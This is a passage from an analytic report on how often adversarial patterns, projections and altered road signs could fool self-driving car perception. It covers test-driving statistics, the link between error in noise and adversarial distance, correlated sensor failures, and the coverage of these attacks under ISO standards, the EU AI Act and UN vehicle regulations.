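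The value of a has to describe the whole vehicle, because an attack that fools a detector may not affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues give this as a main reason for doing their own tests on moving robots. An average can also understate the risk. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the usual robustness score averages over randomly drawn images, whereas a real attacker may be able to choose which image to start from. If an attack works 60% of the time at half of a city's stop signs and never at the other half, a test on random signs gives an a of 0.3, but a is 0.6 for an attacker who knows which signs are vulnerable.

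### What test driving can measure

Even natural failure rates are hard to measure when failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as people. If a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need enough failure-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

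n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is set to that rate, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 observed deaths, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

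This obstacle is greatest before a car goes on sale and shrinks as fleets grow. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. Driving non-stop at the same speed, three million robotaxis would cover 275 million miles in under four hours.

Driving more test miles does not establish what q, the rate of tampering, will be after the test. In principle, inspectors could examine every sign that a test fleet passed. If they found no tampering in 900,000 encounters, they could be 95% confident that q had been below one in 300,000. But that would describe only how people behaved during the test. Vandals might ignore a few test cars with engineers on board but target robotaxis that replace local drivers. Someone might also publish an effective pattern the day after the test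 ends. Testers can allow for seasonal changes in fog, but q can jump a hundredfold because a video becomes popular.

Testers can estimate the attack success rate, a, by attacking the car themselves, but they need many attempts. If three attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Even then, the result covers only the attack that the testers used. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attacker who follows a fixed procedure, regardless of the defender's network, produces predictable inputs that the defender can collect and train on. If the attacker instead designs inputs for the particular network, retraining the network changes those inputs too. The measured a is therefore a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. KataGo's developers found this when new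 attacks beat a version that could already stop the original attack.

### A low error rate with errors close by

A test with random disturbances does give some information about deliberate ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how near an adversarial input must be when a network sometimes errs on noisy images. They treated an image of n values as a point in a space of n dimensions and added random noise with standard deviation σ to every value. They then assumed that a flat boundary separates the images that the network gets right from those it gets wrong, so that the errors fill half of the space. If the network errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

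d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function that appears in the formula for certified robustness. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.33σ away.

This distance does not depend on n, because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry an image across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and exceeds 2.33σ in 1% of cases. The total length of the noise also includes what it adds in every other direction, and is typically σ√n, or 388σ for a 224 × 224 colour image with 150,528 values. The tester's noisy images are therefore about 167 times as far from the original as the nearest error. Because the network handles 99% of these large disturbances correctly, the tester may conclude that small ones are harmless, but an attacker can cause an error with a disturbance of just over 2.33σ towards the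 boundary.

Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error by much less than the error rate falls. If the network errs on one noisy image in a million, the nearest error is 4.75σ away, and at one in a billion it is 6σ away. Cutting the error rate ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, puts the nearest error only about 2.6 times as far away.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several then-current image classifiers. They found the noise level at which each network erred 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images came close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors farther away than predicted. For individual images, errors can also be closer than predicted. For a photograph of a panda, the formula put the nearest "miniature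 poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. It also found a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to boundaries of any shape. If a network of any design errs on 1% of the copies of an input with Gaussian noise added, at least half of all such copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A defence cannot move errors beyond that distance for most copies without also lowering the error rate in noise.

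Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences on noisy and otherwise corrupted images, which can also expose a defence that merely makes the gradient useless to an attacker. These tests take few resources, and manufacturers could run them for every software update. They are much less useful for predicting how a system will respond to stickers or projected images of pedestrians.

### Two channels that fail together

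Engineers often achieve low failure rates by duplication. If a car has two independent ways of detecting an obstacle and each fails once in 1,000 encounters, they fail together about once in a million. Multiplying the rates is correct only if one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail.

Bad weather can make two perception channels fail together far more often than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose there is fog in 1% of encounters with obstacles, and each channel independently misses 10% of obstacles in fog and none in clear air. Each channel fails once in 1,000 encounters on average, so multiplying the rates predicts one joint failure in a million. The actual rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five object detectors on stop signs under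 fog, low sun, obstructions and vandalism, mostly in simulation. Poor light from fog or a low sun affected the detectors most, and combining obstructions with bad weather worsened their performance further.

An attack can make the failures of two channels coincide even in good weather. Let t be the chance that an input that fools the first channel also fools the second. The rate at which both fail is then approximately

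p₁p₂ + qat

where p₁ and p₂ are the channels' natural failure rates. With q at one in 100,000, a at 0.3 and t at 0.5, attacks cause 1.5 joint failures per million encounters and nature causes one. A car with only the first channel would have about 1,000 natural failures and three from attacks. The second channel therefore cuts natural failures a thousandfold but only halves the ones caused by attacks, whose share of all failures rises from 0.3% to 60%. If the second channel were unaffected by the attack, it would still fail only once in 1,000 attacked encounters, and attacks would add just three joint failures per billion.

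The value of duplication therefore depends heavily on t. Two cameras running similar networks may have a high t. A camera and a LiDAR probably have a lower one, although researchers have designed solid objects that mislead both. Vassilev and colleagues treat disagreement among their five detectors as a sign that perception has become unreliable. All five had learned from the same public image collection, which made the comparison fair, but networks trained alike may make the same mistakes. If an attack gave all five the same wrong answer with similar confidence, there would be no disagreement to reveal the failure.

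### Predictable to the attacker

Deception can make a machine less predictable to its user and more predictable to the attacker. With the values above, a passenger faces an extra three-in-a-million chance of a failure at each sign and cannot tell which sign it will be. The person who altered the sign knows where and roughly when the car may fail and what mistake it is meant to make, and expects the attack to work three times in ten. Some attacks, such as the false signs disguised as street art, work far more reliably. The manufacturer and the attacker can both practise on the car, but the manufacturer has to find every kind of pattern that works, while the attacker needs only one.

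An attacker who knows when a failure will happen can also choose how much harm it does. A car that misses a stop sign on an empty road usually continues without incident. Suppose that one in 100 natural misses leads to a collision, but that an attacker picks a junction with steady cross traffic, where one in five does. If attacks caused three times as many misses as occur naturally, they would cause 60 times as many collisions.

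### The objection from cheaper sabotage

The best-known criticism of this research came from inside the field, in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. One co-author was Ian Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had helped to start the research. One of its examples is an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Designing a subtle pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's network. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it works on every network and at every angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car must be able to cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

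They also looked for a real product that someone would want to attack only with changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. This is a strong argument against judging the safety of cars by how well they score against invisible changes. A car that uses a map or the movement of other traffic to cope with a missing stop sign is also protected when its camera misreads a stop sign as decoration.

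The argument is weaker for attacks that add something. Removing a sign does not make a car accelerate towards 85 mph, follow false lane markings into oncoming traffic or brake for a pedestrian who is not there. A saboteur could put up a convincing fake road sign instead, but human drivers would see it too, and somebody would probably report it. Most people would take a pattern that only machines misread for graffiti or an advertisement, so it could stay in place much longer. If 500 automated cars pass each day, a fake sign removed after one day produces 500 encounters, while a pattern that stays for 30 days produces 15,000.

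Few people may want to make a stranger's car crash, just as very few drop bricks from bridges, but one attacker can cause many attacked encounters, and q counts those encounters. Suppose a country's automated cars encounter road signs a billion times a year. At the threshold of one in 300,000, attacks would outnumber natural failures after about 3,300 attacked encounters. One altered sign that 500 automated cars pass each day would produce that many in a week.

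An attacker may want to stop a vehicle rather than crash it, as the San Francisco protesters did with robotaxis and a thief might with a delivery vehicle. Gilmer and colleagues describe fields such as spam and malware, where attackers are motivated by money and constantly adapt to the classifiers meant to stop them. Companies often assume that a motivated attacker can fool a learned malware detector, so they rely on it mainly where attackers have little to gain from trying. Car designers could likewise assume that a learned component can be fooled, and limit what the car may do on the evidence of that component alone.

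The best-supported objection is that few malicious cases have been confirmed on public roads. Researchers with no wish to hurt anyone carried out nearly all the documented attacks on cars with patterns, projections or lasers. This suggests that q has been low so far. If q is below the threshold, engineers prevent more failures by working on natural errors, and Gilmer and colleagues were right to ask researchers to describe a plausible attacker before proposing a defence.

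The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a car's records may not distinguish a missed sign from an empty stretch of road. Investigators would have to examine the sign and know what to look for. In 2018, very few driverless cars were on the road, and attacking them required experts. AI agents can now do some of that expert work. The past rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the present danger on the road, but a poor guide to what will happen when millions of driverless cars are in use.

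### What the rules require

Safety rules for civilian machines mostly treat breakdowns, the limitations of a working system, and hacking as separate problems. A printed pattern that misleads a working network through a working camera does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The most relevant rules are the safety requirements for airliners, three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European Union's AI Act, and two sets of vehicle rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

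| Rule | Subject | Deliberate deception of a learned component | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner system safety | Failures of aircraft systems | Outside the failure limits; separate security rules cover electronic intrusion | Failure analysis and probabilities; for software, a controlled development process |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of vehicle electronics | Not covered | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rates, reviews and tests |
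| ISO 21448 | Limitations of systems that work as designed | Excluded where it is a cybersecurity threat | Scenario analysis, simulation, track and road tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components in vehicles | Indirectly, as a question of robustness | A safety argument based on data, design, tests and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and security of high-risk AI | Covered by name | Technical documents and a conformity assessment |
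| UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattacks on vehicles | Not listed, but manufacturers must consider other relevant risks | Documents, risk assessment and sampled vehicle tests |
| UN rules of 2026 | Safety of automated driving | Possible under general duties on foreseeable conditions and security | Audited management, a safety case, tests and monitoring |

European and American guidance for airliners sets the strictest numerical limit. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Proving this only by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of separate components, which is valid only if the components fail independently. They do not assign a failure probability to software, but follow a development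 process that is stricter when an error could do more harm. An attack on a learned component would undermine the calculation by making supposedly independent channels fail together.

ISO 26262 applies to electronics that malfunction. At its strictest level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. When McAfee's tape made a camera misread a 35 mph sign, no component had broken, so this kind of error largely falls outside the standard. ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, is more relevant because it covers systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation. It calls for manufacturers to search for unknown dangerous scenarios as well as test known ones, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. If a striped fence confuses a stereo camera, the error clearly falls under ISO 21448, but a manufacturer could argue that the same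 error does not if someone put the stripes on the back of a lorry to cause a crash.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the component's errors do not create unreasonable risk. Tests with altered inputs could form part of that evidence, but the document does not set a maximum attack success rate.

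Article 15 of the AI Act addresses deceptive inputs most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs, and it names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must counter where appropriate. The article sets no numerical limit. The law originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

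Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from Article 15 because they have their own approval laws. The Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules under those laws, but carmakers do not have to comply with the article directly. The Act as passed in 2024 applies in full to many medical devices, so a surgical robot with learned control software could fall under it. The Act does not cover weapons.

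For cars, the main security rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). A manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, test the protections and report at least once a year on new attacks. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that these requirements correspond closely to ISO 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

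The regulation's long list of threats includes false satellite-navigation signals, malicious messages from other vehicles, interference with sensors, and tampering with the data a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It has no entry for misleading patterns in the scene. To counter false messages, the vehicle must verify that messages are authentic, but this cannot protect a camera reading a stop sign, because the sign carries no digital signature. The duty to consider "any other relevant risk" could extend to altered signs, but the manufacturer first decides which risks are relevant. If the approval authority never asks about adversarial inputs, it could approve a car that nobody has tested against them.

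On 24 June 2026 UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. One part, UN Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The other part is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States and China. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each of these countries is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law, but may decline if it gives a reason. The Straits Times' summary gives January 2027 as the starting date for the rules, while *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, mentions about one month after adoption. January fits the usual six-month wait for a binding UN regulation.

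In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A safety case sets out claims about the vehicle, with arguments and evidence for them. This approach has one advantage against deception, because attackers could learn to avoid whatever a fixed test covers. But the result depends on how hard the assessor questions the manufacturer's claims.

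The draft rules require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's account, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This benchmark could help settle the argument about easier forms of sabotage. A careful driver who does not know the junction may drive past a stop sign that has fallen into a hedge, so an automated car might be excused for doing the same. The same driver would stop at a sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that did not stop would fall short of the benchmark, regardless of who put the stickers there or why.

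The draft also requires manufacturers to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions in their tests. Researchers have published attacks on road signs for nearly a decade, so a manufacturer would find it hard to call an altered sign unforeseeable. Much of the evidence would come from simulation, and UN News (2026) reports that virtual test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Strictly applied, these criteria could rule out using a simulator that does not reproduce laser timing to show that a car resists false LiDAR points. The rules do not apply to driver-assistance systems that keep a car in its lane while a person watches the road, and many of the production cars that researchers deceived had such systems.

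Regulators could learn how often attacks happen if manufacturers had to report them. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that cars must record data around safety events, which would help investigators after a crash. But under the proposed reporting guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the duty to report security problems applies to threats to the car's safety-related electronic control units. A sticker on a road sign does not interfere with a control unit, so a manufacturer might record the resulting crash as an ordinary perception error. The authorities would then have no count of attacks from which to estimate q. In September 2026, the UN's task force on vehicle cybersecurity had a review of the new regulation's security requirements on its agenda (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It could use the review to ask for separate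 reports of altered signs, projections and false sensor signals.
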